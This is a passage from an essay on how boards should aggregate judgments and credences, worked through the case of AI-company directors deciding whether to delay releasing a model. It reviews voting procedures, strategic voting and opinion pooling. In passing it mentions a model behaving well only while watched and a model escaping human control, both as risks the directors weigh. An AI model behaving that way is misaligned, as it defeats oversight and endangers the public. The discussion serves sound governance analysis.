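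Zhu (2013), in *Group polarization on corporate boards*, found signs of polarisation in the prices companies paid to buy other companies. Boards whose members had on average approved high premiums over the market price in earlier deals tended to approve even higher ones, while boards whose members had approved low premiums tended to approve even lower ones. Zhu had to infer the directors' leanings from their past deals, because outsiders rarely hear what directors say in meetings. The board in the worked example may be less prone to polarisation than a board of five balancing directors, because its members start out split three to two on both P and Q.

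Boards may also fail to disagree at all. For *What do boards really do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013) read the board minutes of eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive on only about 3 per cent of the issues they discussed, and on 99 per cent they had only one option to consider. Minutes can leave out arguments, and executives may drop a proposal they expect the board to reject, so there was probably more disagreement than the minutes show. Even so, a director like A, who alone wants to delay a finished product, would go against the usual habits of a boardroom.

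### Asking AI models for a second opinion

The directors of an AI company might ask several AI models about Q, perhaps after letting the models discuss it. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six language models on moral dilemmas. Each model answered alone, and then two or three copies of it discussed the dilemma for six rounds.

All six models became more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save others, such as by pushing someone to their death. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, the shift was clear only in groups of three. The reasons seemed to differ, with some models becoming more impartial between people and others more willing to break rules.

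Across the six models, there was no significant change in dilemmas where the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. Releasing a product is closer to those cases. Much more capable models have also since replaced the six, so a board should not count on a shift of any particular size or direction.

The experiment does show that a discussion among copies of one model can produce a different answer than the model gives alone. If three copies agree after a discussion, they have therefore not reached that answer independently. A board that consults models should use different ones and question each before it sees another's answer. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest adding dissenting voices to the discussion, though they have not tested whether this helps.

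### Running the discussion

Each director should write down a view on P and on Q, with reasons, before hearing anyone else's. The best evidence comes from Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They asked 2,159 people to judge everyday disputes from an online forum, such as whether it is wrong to hide from a partner that one is a millionaire. Some participants then saw how the forum's users had split, but not their arguments. Of these participants, 15.9 per cent changed their verdict or became less confident in it, compared with 5.3 per cent of a control group that saw nothing about other people's views. The share was 27.3 per cent among those who learned they were in the minority and 7.9 per cent among those in the majority.

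Other participants saw only how certain each side was. They weakened in 18.5 per cent of cases when their own side was less certain, and in 5.3 per cent otherwise. When people could see both the split and the certainty, being on the more certain side helped those in the majority hold firm but made no clear difference to those in the minority.

An early show of hands could therefore change directors' minds before anyone had given a reason. A show of hands on R would be especially unfortunate, because A would be alone against four colleagues. She might give up P or Q to fit in, even though a majority of the board agrees with her on each. Directors have more at stake than people reading about strangers' quarrels, and more practice at disagreeing, so the size of the effect on a board is unknown.

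The board should then debate P and Q in separate sessions. None of these experiments compared separate debates with a combined one, so the case for separating them rests mostly on logic. An engineer who understands the tests deserves special attention on P but not on Q. Separate sessions also make it harder for a director who wants release to present a view about benefits as a low estimate of the risk. The deliberative polls offer some indirect support, since rankings became more orderly mainly among people who ended up knowing more. That is a reason to give the safety evidence its own session, with experts who interpret it differently.

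During both sessions the chair should avoid taking interim votes or pressing for consensus. The organisers of deliberative polls let people argue about what a policy would do, but discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer. A director could follow the same rule by saying that the tests would miss a model that behaves well only while someone is watching, without adding that she favours delay. Luskin and colleagues did not vary the features of the polls one at a time, so nobody knows how much this rule contributed to the lack of polarisation, but a board could try it with almost no effort.

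Management should bring the board worked-out plans for delay, for limited release and for the option it recommends. The Israeli minutes show that boards rarely get such a choice, but not that they would decide better with one. The chair could also ask one director to argue against management's recommendation. There is less evidence for this, and directors may find it easier to ignore a colleague who is playing a part than A, whose objections are sincere.

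After the discussion and before any formal vote, the directors should privately write down their views on P and Q again. In Keshmirian's experiments, only the second private ratings showed that the groups' verdicts had not changed their members' minds. Anyone who has changed position should say why. If D now rejects P, D's note should name the evidence that changed D's mind, so the others can check whether it should change theirs too.

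## Choosing a voting procedure that keeps the board consistent

Suppose the discussion changes nobody's mind. Majorities still accept P (the risk is above the safety bar) and Q (no benefit justifies exceeding the bar), but four of the five directors still reject R (the company has a duty to delay), which follows from P and Q. The board now needs a procedure that cannot produce such a contradiction, and by List and Pettit's theorem, any such procedure must give up at least one of their other conditions. The directors can choose which one, and their choice may decide whether the company releases the model.

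### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Under the premise-based procedure, the directors vote on P and Q and then work out R by logic. P and Q each pass by three votes to two, so the board accepts R and delays the model. The minutes then contain a complete argument for the decision. However, the board gives up systematicity, because its judgment on R no longer depends on what the directors think about R. It delays the model even though four of the five directors think the company has no duty to do so.

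Under the conclusion-based procedure, the directors vote only on R. R fails by four votes to one, so the company releases the model. The board takes no official view on P or Q, so it gives up completeness as well as systematicity. If an employee asks why the company is releasing the model, the board can say only that most directors wanted to.

The French Constituent Assembly faced this choice in 1789, when it debated whether to have a second legislative chamber. In *Collective Wisdom*, List retells a simplified account by the social theorist Jon Elster, in which three groups of roughly equal size disagreed about one moral premise and one factual premise. The reactionaries thought a second chamber would stabilise the regime, which they did not want. The radicals wanted stability but thought a second chamber would undermine it. Only the moderates both wanted stability and expected a second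 chamber to provide it. The Assembly voted on the conclusion and rejected the second chamber. If everyone had instead voted honestly on the two premises, both would have passed, committing France to a second chamber that two-thirds of the Assembly opposed.

### Voting in sequence

A board can also take the claims one at a time. In what List, in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, calls a sequential priority procedure, the members vote on a claim only if their earlier decisions leave it open. Otherwise they accept whatever follows from those decisions. The board stays consistent, but the result depends on the order:

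- If the directors decide P and Q before R, they accept both and must then accept R. The company delays.
- If they decide R and P before Q, they reject R, accept P and must then reject Q. The company releases the model, and its official view is that benefits can justify exceeding the bar.
- If they decide R and Q before P, they reject R, accept Q and must then reject P. The company releases the model, and its official view is that the risk is not above the bar.

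Four of the six orders lead to release, so a chair who controls the order can control the decision. The last result in the list is the most worrying, because the board would record a reassuring finding about safety that three of its five members think is false. Engineers reading the minutes could not tell that the finding came from the order of the votes rather than from the tests.

Boards often vote in sequence without planning to, because questions come up at different meetings. A board that had already accepted both P and Q would have no separate vote to take on a proposed release. It would have to delay the release or reopen one of its earlier decisions.

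### Larger majorities, the closest consistent view, and delegation

Another option is to require more than a bare majority to accept a claim. List and Pettit report that a group voting on *k* claims will never contradict itself if it requires more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes for each judgment. For P, Q and R, that means more than two-thirds, or four directors out of five. This works because if more than two-thirds of the directors accepted each of P, Q and "not R", fewer than a third would reject each one, so at least one director would have to accept all three, which no consistent director can do.

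On this board, only "not R" has four votes, so the board decides that it has no duty to delay and leaves P and Q open. If R had failed by only three votes to two, the board would have had no view on anything, and the model would have stayed unreleased by default, which is what A wants. The rule can also lead the board to accept both reasons but not the conclusion. This would happen if P and Q each had four votes and R had three, unless the board had also agreed to accept whatever follows from its judgments. List mentions the UN Security Council and the EU Council of Ministers as bodies that often fail to reach a view because they need broad agreement.

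The distance-based rule selects the consistent set of judgments closest to the directors' own. To measure closeness, the secretary counts how many of the directors' individual verdicts each consistent set contradicts.

| Possible view of the board | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept P, Q and R (delay) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Accept only P (release) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
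| Accept only Q (release) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Reject all three (release) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

The lowest total is 6, so the company releases the model, but two reasons for releasing it are tied. The board can say either that benefits may justify the risk or that the risk is not above the bar, and the rule does not determine which.

Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021), in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, propose considering how unhappy each member is instead of adding up all the disagreements. One of the rules they consider picks the view that minimises the largest disagreement any member has with it. Here the first three views in the table, which include delay, tie because none of them contradicts any member on more than two claims. Another rule minimises the gap between the most and least satisfied members. The gap is 2 for every view in the table, so all four tie.

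Another difficulty with looking for the closest view is that the board's position on one claim can change because directors change their minds about another. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives an example with seven judges, using a related rule that picks the consistent view whose least popular part has the most support. When two judges change their minds and decide that the defendant had a duty to take care, the panel drops its finding that he was negligent, even though no judge has changed position on negligence. The distance-based rule gives the same results for these votes. A board that used it might similarly abandon a moral principle because two directors reread a test report and changed their minds about the facts.

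Finally, the directors can let the chair decide, which gives up anonymity. If A chairs the board, the company delays the model. Any other director would release it, B and D because they think the benefits justify the risk, and C and E because they think the risk is below the bar. List and Pettit suggest a milder version in which the chair decides only when the members' votes contradict one another, and members can appeal. The votes on this board do, so the chair would still decide unless someone appealed.

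Directors could also divide the work by expertise, with some judging P and others judging Q, which can improve accuracy. If each director has a 70 per cent chance of being right about P, independently of the others, a majority of the five is right about 84 per cent of the time. A single specialist who is right 90 per cent of the time does better. But suppose B alone judges P and C alone judges Q. B accepts P and C accepts Q, so the board has to delay, even though both want to release the model. Nehring proves that, for a wide class of decisions, results like this are always possible when entirely separate groups judge different reasons.

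The procedures compare as follows.

| Procedure | P | Q | R | Action | Conditions it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Yes | Yes | Yes | Delay | Systematicity |
| Conclusion-based | No view | No view | No | Release | Completeness, systematicity |
| Sequential | Depends on order | Depends on order | Depends on order | Either | Systematicity |
| Four votes out of five | No view | No view | No | Release | Completeness, sometimes deductive closure |
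| Distance-based | Tied | Tied | No | Release | Systematicity |
| Chair decides | Chair's view | Chair's view | Chair's view | Either | Anonymity |

### How often each procedure is right

Suppose that P and Q each have a correct answer, and that each director has a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right, independently of the other directors and of her answer to the other question. The board's chances of reaching the right conclusion about R are then:

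| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q are both true, so the company should delay | 70% | 48% |
| Only one of them is true | 86% | 93% |
| Neither is true | 97% | 99% |

When P and Q are both true, a premise-based board needs a majority to be right about each. The chance of this is 0.84 × 0.84, or about 0.70. Under the conclusion-based procedure, a director votes for delay only if she accepts both premises, and the chance of that is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A majority will therefore probably fail to vote for delay. Enlarging the board would make this worse. List shows that if each member's accuracy on two premises is between 50 and about 71 per cent, then as the group grows, the conclusion-based procedure becomes almost certain to reject a true conclusion and the premise-based procedure becomes almost certain to accept it.

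The conclusion-based procedure does better when a premise is false, because a director can then reject R by accident. For example, if the risk is above the bar but Q is false, a director who gets both questions wrong will still correctly vote against R. Mistakes can also cancel out under the premise-based procedure, but less often. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, therefore distinguish reaching the truth for the right reasons from reaching it for any reasons. They find that the premise-based procedure is clearly better at the first, but that the conclusion-based procedure is sometimes more reliable at the second.

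In this example, a premise-based board gets both premises right 70 per cent of the time, regardless of which are true. The chance that a majority of the directors each get both right is only 48 per cent. This difference matters to a company that will judge other models, because a board that is right about this one by luck may use the same bad reasoning on the next.

If all four combinations of true and false premises are equally likely, the two procedures are about equally accurate: the premise-based one is right 85 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based one 84 per cent. They differ mainly in the mistakes they make. When the company should delay, the conclusion-based procedure wrongly releases the model 52 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for the premise-based one. When only one premise is true, the premise-based procedure wrongly delays the model 14 per cent of the time,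 against 7 per cent for the conclusion-based one. A would say that a wrongful release is much worse. B and D could reply that a needless delay also leads to deaths if the model would have helped to find new treatments. So even if the directors judge the procedures only by their accuracy, they have to address part of their moral disagreement.

These figures also assume that moral claims can be right or wrong. Cognitivists think they can, whereas non-cognitivists think that someone who asserts Q is expressing an attitude, not stating a truth. If the non-cognitivists are right, it makes no sense to give a director a 70 per cent chance of being right about Q, and we can compare voting procedures only by how accurate they make the board's view on P.

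Even if Q has a correct answer, nobody has a record of how often these directors get such questions right. If their accuracy on Q were 40 per cent, a majority of them would be right only 32 per cent of the time, and the board would do better to let any one director decide. The calculation also assumes that their errors are independent, which is unlikely. It can reasonably be used to compare the procedures, but not to estimate how likely a real board is to be right about morality.

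The premise-based procedure can also fail badly on purely factual questions. List imagines a space agency's board judging whether a shuttle is safe. The shuttle is safe only if every component works. If there is a fault, each member may have a better than even chance of sensing that something is wrong, but a much lower chance of identifying the faulty part. When the board votes on the components one by one, each passes, and the board declares a dangerous shuttle safe. A single vote on the whole shuttle would probably have caught the problem.

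An AI company's board could make this mistake with P. If its directors voted separately on whether the model posed too great a risk of helping someone build a biological weapon, of enabling cyberattacks, or of escaping human control, the board might clear it on each risk even though most directors thought it too dangerous overall. The directors should discuss the risks separately but vote on P as a single claim.

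### Voting for the result one wants

So far the directors have voted honestly. But under the premise-based procedure, B can see that honest votes will lead to delay. If B votes against P despite believing it, P fails by three votes to two and the company releases the model. D could do the same, and C or E could get the same result by voting against Q.

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish outcome-oriented voters, who care mainly about the conclusion, from reason-oriented voters, who care mainly about getting the group to accept the right premises. Reason-oriented directors have no reason to misstate their views when voting on premises. An outcome-oriented director should vote for every premise if she accepts the conclusion and against every premise if she does not. If all five directors were outcome-oriented, director A would vote for P and Q and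 the others against both, so both would fail four to one. Dietrich and List prove that when everyone is outcome-oriented, the two procedures always lead to the same decision.

The company would therefore release the model under either procedure, but the minutes would differ. An honest vote on R would leave no finding about the risk in them, whereas a strategic vote on the premises would leave a four-to-one finding that the risk is not above the bar, although only C and E believe this. Such a finding is worse than none, because staff may rely on it when they plan the safeguards for the next model.

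Nobody gains by lying in a single vote on R, which is a real advantage of the conclusion-based procedure. No procedure can offer this protection and also settle the reasons in an acceptable way. List reports a theorem that, for claims connected like P, Q and R, any procedure that removes every opportunity for manipulation must do at least one of the following:

- fail for some combinations of members' judgments
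- treat members unequally
- overrule judgments that all the members share
- leave some claims undecided
- produce inconsistent results.

Botan and colleagues find that their egalitarian rules are open to manipulation too.

Open discussion may help in two ways that List mentions. A director who argues for P and then votes against it risks her reputation, and people who talk together may start to think more about the group's interests than their own. He considers it an open question how far a group can rely on either. The private notes that the directors wrote before and after their discussion offer some further protection. If B wrote both times that the risk was above the bar, B would have to explain a vote against P, provided somebody compared the notes with the votes. A determined manipulator could also lie in the notes, but would have to plan ahead.

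### When everyone rejects the result

The premise-based procedure can even impose a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit give a fuller version of the case in which employees consider giving up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. The employees agree only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

| | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
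|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three conditions passes by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure the three employees must give up a pay rise they all want to keep.

This cannot happen to the five directors if they vote on only two premises. If three accept P and three accept Q, at least one must accept both, as A does. But suppose the directors had also agreed that the duty to delay depends on a third premise, that a delay would make the public safer. A might reject this because she expects a competitor to release a similar model within weeks. If the other four accept it, all three premises would pass, and the company would have to delay although no director thought it should.

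A board can prevent this by requiring larger majorities. Nehring shows that when a decision depends on *K* conditions that must all hold, requiring more than 1 − 1/*K* of the votes on each condition is enough. With three conditions, a five-member board would need four votes on each. More complicated rules may have no such remedy. If a board would delay a model whenever at least three of five warning signs were present, any method of judging each sign separately, other than letting one director decide, would sometimes overrule a unanimous board.

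Nehring doubts that a group is always wrong to overrule a choice all its members agree on. He imagines two people considering an investment that pays back ten times the stake, but only if two unrelated events both happen. One gives the first event a 90 per cent chance and the second a 10 per cent chance, and the other believes the reverse. Each therefore puts the chance of success at 9 per cent and wants to decline the investment. But if they average their estimates for each event, the chance of success is 25 per cent and the investment looks excellent.

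If the two are investing their own money, Nehring thinks the case for respecting their shared wish to decline is strong, since people are entitled to make their own mistakes. But if they are trustees investing for a child, they have no personal stake, and their judgments matter only as evidence. He thinks their judgments about the two events contain all the relevant evidence, so their agreement about the investment adds nothing. He admits the odd consequence that either trustee acting alone should decline the investment, but the two together may be right to make it.

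The employees are like the people investing their own money, because they would bear both the danger and the loss of pay. The directors are more like the trustees, because most of the people they put at risk have no part in the decision. A delay that all the directors oppose is therefore easier to defend than a pay cut that all the employees oppose.

However, Nehring's argument works best when members reach their conclusions only from the premises. B might have started from a firm conviction that withholding this model would be wrong, and rejected Q for that reason. B's view of the release would then contain information that a vote on the premises could miss. Nehring also assumes that the members know one another's judgments and have nothing left to discuss. If five real directors all opposed a decision that their own premises required, they would have good reason to check whether they had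 left out a premise. They could also reverse the decision at their next meeting.

### Giving reasons, and what people prefer

List describes two extreme views about whether a group should decide on the reasons for its actions. On the minimal liberal view, a group should decide only what to do and leave the reasons to its members. A legislature might agree unanimously to protect a natural habitat while some members value its beauty, others its wildlife and others its religious importance. Declaring that the habitat is part of God's creation would needlessly offend atheists who support the policy. On the comprehensive deliberative view, a group should also decide on its reasons, so that it can defend its actions when challenged and stay consistent from one decision to the next.

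A company releasing a potentially dangerous model seems closer to the deliberative case. Regulators and employees will want to know whether the board thought the model was safe or thought the danger was worth it, because the two judgments call for different safeguards. If the board thought the danger was worth it, for example, staff should watch for signs of harm from the first day. The board has to decide whether the bar is absolute, but it need not decide whether the reason is human rights, religious duty or the interests of future generations.

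Ordinary people do not seem to have a firm preference between the procedures. In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, Bonnefon asked 1,092 people in 2007 about seven company administrators deciding whether to move an employee to a new position. In one version, the position required someone young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both. Depending on the version, between 35 and 52 per cent of participants preferred separate votes on the criteria.

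Participants found a single vote simpler, and those who felt this most strongly were more likely to prefer it. Support for separate votes, which would give the employee the position, was higher when she would want it than when nobody wanted it. Support was also somewhat higher when few people were likely to meet both criteria, such as being young and having long experience of managing teams.

In *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, Bonnefon (2009) then showed that the same person may switch procedures when the wording changes. He gave 260 people the verdicts of seven experts on whether an employee was competent and motivated. One majority of the experts judged the employee competent and another judged the employee motivated, and 61 per cent of participants concluded that the employee was both. When participants later saw the same pattern of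 votes on whether the employee was "incompetent" and "unmotivated", only 45 per cent concluded that the employee was both. A second experiment with 244 other people found a similar shift when the question was whether the employee had at least one of the two qualities. Participants always saw the positive version first, so the order may have affected the results.

People in these experiments tended to favour whichever procedure was kinder to the employee. It is hard to say which of a board's decisions would be kinder, since releasing the model would please the staff who built it and delaying it might protect strangers. But the results are a good reason to choose a procedure before anyone knows which decision it will produce, and to be suspicious of a director who argues for a different one after the votes are in.

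Bonnefon also cites older research on juries that supports starting with the reasons. Juries that first tried to agree on the facts worked more thoroughly and were more satisfied with their deliberations than juries that began with the verdict. In another experiment, people who disagreed with the group's verdict accepted it more readily if the group had discussed the question element by element. That could matter a lot on a board where four directors may have to carry out a delay they voted against.

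### Which procedure to use

List argues that the same pattern of votes can call for different procedures in different settings. Suppose three judges all think a defendant should go to prison, but each thinks he committed a different crime. They should vote on each crime separately and acquit him, because a court must be able to say what someone is guilty of. Now suppose three judges all think a trial was unfair, but each points to a different flaw. List leans towards a single vote on whether to hold a new trial, because the greater danger is that an unfair conviction will stand.

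The premise-based procedure suits decisions that a company will have to justify, that affect people outside it, and that will set a precedent. The directors must also be able to judge the reasons separately and willing to vote on them honestly. The release decision meets most of these conditions, so the board in the worked example has a good case for using this procedure and delaying the model. The board should treat P as one claim, and reopen the premises only if someone produces new evidence or finds a mistake in the agreed link between the reasons and the conclusion. Without that restriction, the four directors who want to release the model could keep calling for new votes until a premise failed.

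The conclusion-based procedure is better for one-off decisions that need no shared explanation, such as whether to sponsor a conference. It is also better when directors can judge a decision as a whole more reliably than the separate reasons for it, or when they are likely to vote strategically. A board that settles connected questions over several months is in effect voting in sequence, so it should fix the order in advance and vote on reasons before the decisions that depend on them.

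A four-vote requirement makes sense for commitments the company means to keep for years, such as adopting Q as permanent policy, as long as the directors know what will happen if the vote falls short. On the present board Q has only three votes, so the company would have no permanent policy on absolute limits and would have to revisit the question with each new model. The distance-based rule is more useful as a check than as a way of deciding. If it selects a different action than the board's usual procedure, as it does here, the directors know that their decision depends heavily on how they counted the votes. Delegation is best for emergencies and for technical questions that one or two directors clearly understand better than the rest.

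## Combining degrees of confidence instead of votes

The voting procedures all treat a director who is nearly certain of a claim the same as one who only just accepts it. The company secretary could instead ask the directors for their credences in P (the risk is above the safety bar) and Q (no benefit justifies exceeding the bar) and combine the numbers. Philosophers and statisticians call this opinion pooling. Suppose the directors answer as follows.

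| Director | Credence in P | Credence in Q | Credence in R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

R, the claim that there is a duty to delay, is true only if P and Q are both true. Each director regards P and Q as independent, meaning that learning whether one is true would not change her credence in the other. Her credence in R is therefore her credence in P multiplied by her credence in Q. Each director's credence is above one half in the claims she accepted in the earlier votes and below one half in those she rejected.

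### Linear pooling

The simplest method, linear pooling, is a weighted average. If x₁ to xₙ are the members' credences in a claim, and w₁ to wₙ are the members' weights, which add up to 1, then

pooled credence = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

With equal weights, the board's credence is 0.58 in P, 0.58 in Q and 0.29 in R. As in the vote, the board leans towards both reasons and against the conclusion, but this time its views are consistent. Similarly, a commuter can consistently think that her train will probably be on time and that she will probably get a seat, yet doubt that both will happen.

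*Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) describes several properties of linear pooling. If all the directors have the same credence in a claim, the board has it too, and the board's credence never falls outside the range of theirs. The board's credence in a claim also depends only on the directors' credences in that claim, so a director can't change it by changing only her credence in another. When there are at least three possibilities, linear pooling is the only method that both preserves a credence all the directors share and ignores their credences in other claims.

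However, linear pooling does not preserve independence. If P and Q were independent for the board, its credence in R would be 0.58 × 0.58, or about 0.34, instead of 0.29. Suppose a new test proves P. The board's credence in Q would drop from 0.58 to 0.29 ÷ 0.58 = 0.5, although every director thinks the test has no bearing on Q. This is because learning P in effect gives more weight to the directors who expected it. The weights of C and E, who doubted P but are confident of Q, would each fall from 20 per cent to 7 per cent.

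Elkin and Pettigrew think such a shift can be reasonable. In their example, Daniel thinks the racehorse Sugar probably won yesterday, and Fang thinks she probably lost. When they read that Sugar won, Daniel's opinion about today's race deserves more weight than before. But it would be odd for the board to trust B more about morality because B was right about a safety test. If each director updated on the test result before the secretary averaged their credences, the board's credence in Q would stay at 0.58, so updating before averaging seems better for moral claims.

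Losing independence can also cost money. In another of the book's examples, Bill and Sue disagree about how likely a biased coin is to land heads and how likely it is to rain, but agree that the coin has nothing to do with the weather. They average their credences in each combination of coin and weather, but also keep treating the two as independent, which gives them two prices for every bet on a combination. A bookmaker who buys each of the four bets at the lower of its two prices pays $947.50 in total and is certain to collect $1,000. Bill and Sue lose money only because they use two incompatible sets of numbers, though Elkin and Pettigrew count the loss against linear pooling. A board would avoid this loss if it used only its averaged credences in the four combinations of P and Q and never multiplied 0.58 by 0.58.

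### Geometric pooling

Geometric pooling multiplies credences instead of adding them. The secretary first lists possibilities of which exactly one must be true, such as the four combinations of P and Q. For each possibility S, she raises every member's credence to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results:

g(S) = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

She then divides each g(S) by the total for all the possibilities, so that the pooled credences add up to 1.

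When there are only two possibilities, this amounts to taking the geometric mean of the members' odds. A's odds on P are 9 to 1, B's and D's are 4 to 1, and C's and E's are 1 to 4. B's and D's odds cancel out C's and E's, so the product of all five is 9. Its fifth root is about 1.55, which corresponds to a credence of about 0.61. The calculation for Q is the same. Pooling over the four combinations gives R a credence of about 0.37, which is 0.61 squared, so P and Q are still independent.

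Elkin and Pettigrew warn that geometric pooling does not always preserve independence. It does here because the secretary pools over exactly the four combinations of P and Q, but it might not if she divided the possibilities more finely. A more reliable advantage is that the board's credences come out the same whether the directors update on a new test result before or after she pools their credences.

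The main drawback is that the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. Rodrigo and Stefan both have a credence of 0.5 that it will stay dry, but Rodrigo thinks light rain is twice as likely as heavy rain and Stefan thinks the reverse. Their pooled credence in no rain is 0.5 if the list is rain and no rain, but 0.52 if it is heavy rain, light rain and no rain, even though they agreed on 0.5. The effect on the board is larger. If the secretary had listed only "R" and "not R", the pooled credence in R would be 0.26 instead of 0.37.

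### Sharing evidence before pooling

Averaging can make a group more accurate. Suppose three people guess that a marrow weighs 100, 94 and 93 kilograms, and it actually weighs 91. The average of their squared errors is about 31, but the squared error of their average guess is about 22. Elkin and Pettigrew show that whenever people's estimates differ, the squared error of the average estimate is smaller than the average of the squared errors. The same is true of credences, if we score them by their squared distance from 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. This is a good reason to average the directors' credences in P, and also in Q if moral claims can be true.

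But linear pooling can waste some of what the directors know. Suppose two doctors independently conclude that a dose is right, one with a credence of 0.97 and the other with 0.96. Each doctor's opinion supports the other's, so their combined credence should arguably be higher than 0.97, but a linear pool cannot exceed that figure.

In a stranger example from Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), an urn contains many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer asks whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely odd or even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say odd, the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the total is two, which is even. Any method that kept their unanimous opinion would give the wrong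 answer. But if the two heard each other's answers, they would both correct themselves.

Geometric pooling can also lose evidence. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, Taj sees 20 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Ursula sees 80 heads in 200 other tosses. If they geometrically pool their credences after the tosses, the result is the same as if they had pooled their original credences and then learned of only 50 heads in 150 tosses, half of what they saw between them. A board should therefore discuss the safety evidence first and pool only the disagreement that remains.

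### Pooling before or after deciding

A credence in R does not settle what to do, because a small chance of a very bad mistake can outweigh a large chance of a modest gain. Suppose the directors agree on a common scale. Releasing the model is 10 units worse than delaying it if R is true, and 3 units better if R is false. (An absolutist may reject any such number, but assume for now that A, C and E accept these.) For someone whose credence in R is r, the expected value of release compared with delay is

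3 × (1 − r) − 10 × r = 3 − 13r

Release is therefore better if r is below 3/13, or about 0.23. The expected advantage of release is +0.92 for B, C, D and E, and −7.53 for A. The result depends on whether the directors combine their decisions or their credences.

| Method | Credence in R | Value of release compared with delay | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each director decides, then the board votes | None for the board | +0.92 for four directors, −7.53 for A | Release |
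| Linear pooling of R | 0.29 | −0.77 | Delay |
| Linear pooling of P and Q, then multiplying | 0.34 | −1.37 | Delay |
| Geometric pooling over the four combinations | 0.37 | −1.81 | Delay |
| Median credence in R | 0.16 | +0.92 | Release |

A vote counts A's strong objection the same as B's mild support. Linear pooling reflects the difference, and −0.77 is the average of the five directors' own values. The choice of pooling method can also change the decision. If release were 4.5 units better when R is false, the threshold would rise to about 0.31. The board would then release the model if it pooled R directly, but delay it if it pooled P and Q separately and multiplied the results.

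Taking account of confidence rewards exaggeration. Given the others' credences, A can make the linear pool favour delay by reporting any credence in R above about 0.51. If her true credence were 0.4 and she reported it, the board would release the model, so she would have a reason to report 0.6 instead. The other four could exaggerate too, but they have less room because their credences are already close to zero. Two of them would have to report zero to bring about a release if A reported her true credence of 0.81, and all four would have to if she reported 1.

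Geometric pooling is even easier to manipulate. If A reported a credence of 1 in R, she would be giving "not R" a credence of zero. Because the method multiplies credences, the pooled credence in "not R" would also be zero, and the board would become certain of R even if the other directors strongly doubted it. If another director reported a credence of zero in R, both possibilities would get zero and the formula would give no result.

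The median (the middle of the five credences) removes this temptation, because it stays at 0.16 whether A reports 0.2 or 1. But it also ignores her confidence when it is sincere and well founded, even though the board asked for credences to take such confidence into account. The median can also bring back the contradiction that linear pooling avoids. The directors' median credence is 0.8 in both P and Q. Two claims that are each 80 per cent likely have at least a 60 per cent chance of both being true, but the median credence in R is only 0.16. A board that multiplied the medians of P and Q would have a credence of 0.64 in R and would delay the model, so the result depends, as with voting, on whether the board starts from the reasons or the conclusion.

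The directors' private notes partly protect against exaggeration, just as they do against strategic voting. The secretary could also collect the credences before the board agrees on the scale, so that nobody knows how high a credence would have to be to change the decision.

### Agreeing for conflicting reasons

So far the directors have agreed on how bad a wrongful release would be. Often they will disagree about that too, which creates a new problem. Suppose F and G are the only directors of another AI company. F thinks releasing the company's model carries a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a catastrophe would be 500 times as bad as the release is good. G puts the risk at 10 per cent but thinks a catastrophe would be only 5 times as bad.

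Both directors favour release because each expects a loss equal to half the benefit (0.001 × 500 = 0.5 for F and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for G). But if the company averages their risks and their weights separately, it gets a 5.05 per cent risk of something 252.5 times as bad as the release is good. The expected loss is then about 12.8 times the benefit, so the company should refuse a release that both directors want. Nearly all of this loss comes from pairing G's risk with F's weight (0.1 × 500 = 50), a combination that neither director accepts.

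In economics, the Pareto principle is the rule that a group should prefer whatever all its members prefer. It is hard to object to when the members also have the same reasons. Mongin argues that it has no force when their reasons conflict, a situation he calls spurious unanimity. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* lists this among his important conceptual contributions.

His main example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer, fast-modernising neighbour. Some expect the bridge to bring in so many foreign products and people that the old way of life will disappear, and they would welcome that. The rest love the old way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people agree. Each group may have thought carefully, but their reasons for wanting the bridge conflict, so in Mongin's view the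 organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build.

More formally, he argues that an outside decision-maker needs reasons and has to get them from the reasons of the people concerned, since a bare preference is not a reason. If those reasons conflict, the decision-maker has no basis for choosing. A defender of the Pareto principle could reply that people are entitled to get what they all want even if their reasons conflict. That is a good reply when they bear the consequences themselves, but it is much weaker for F and G, who are deciding for strangers. Nehring gave the same reason when he compared people investing their own money with trustees investing for a child.

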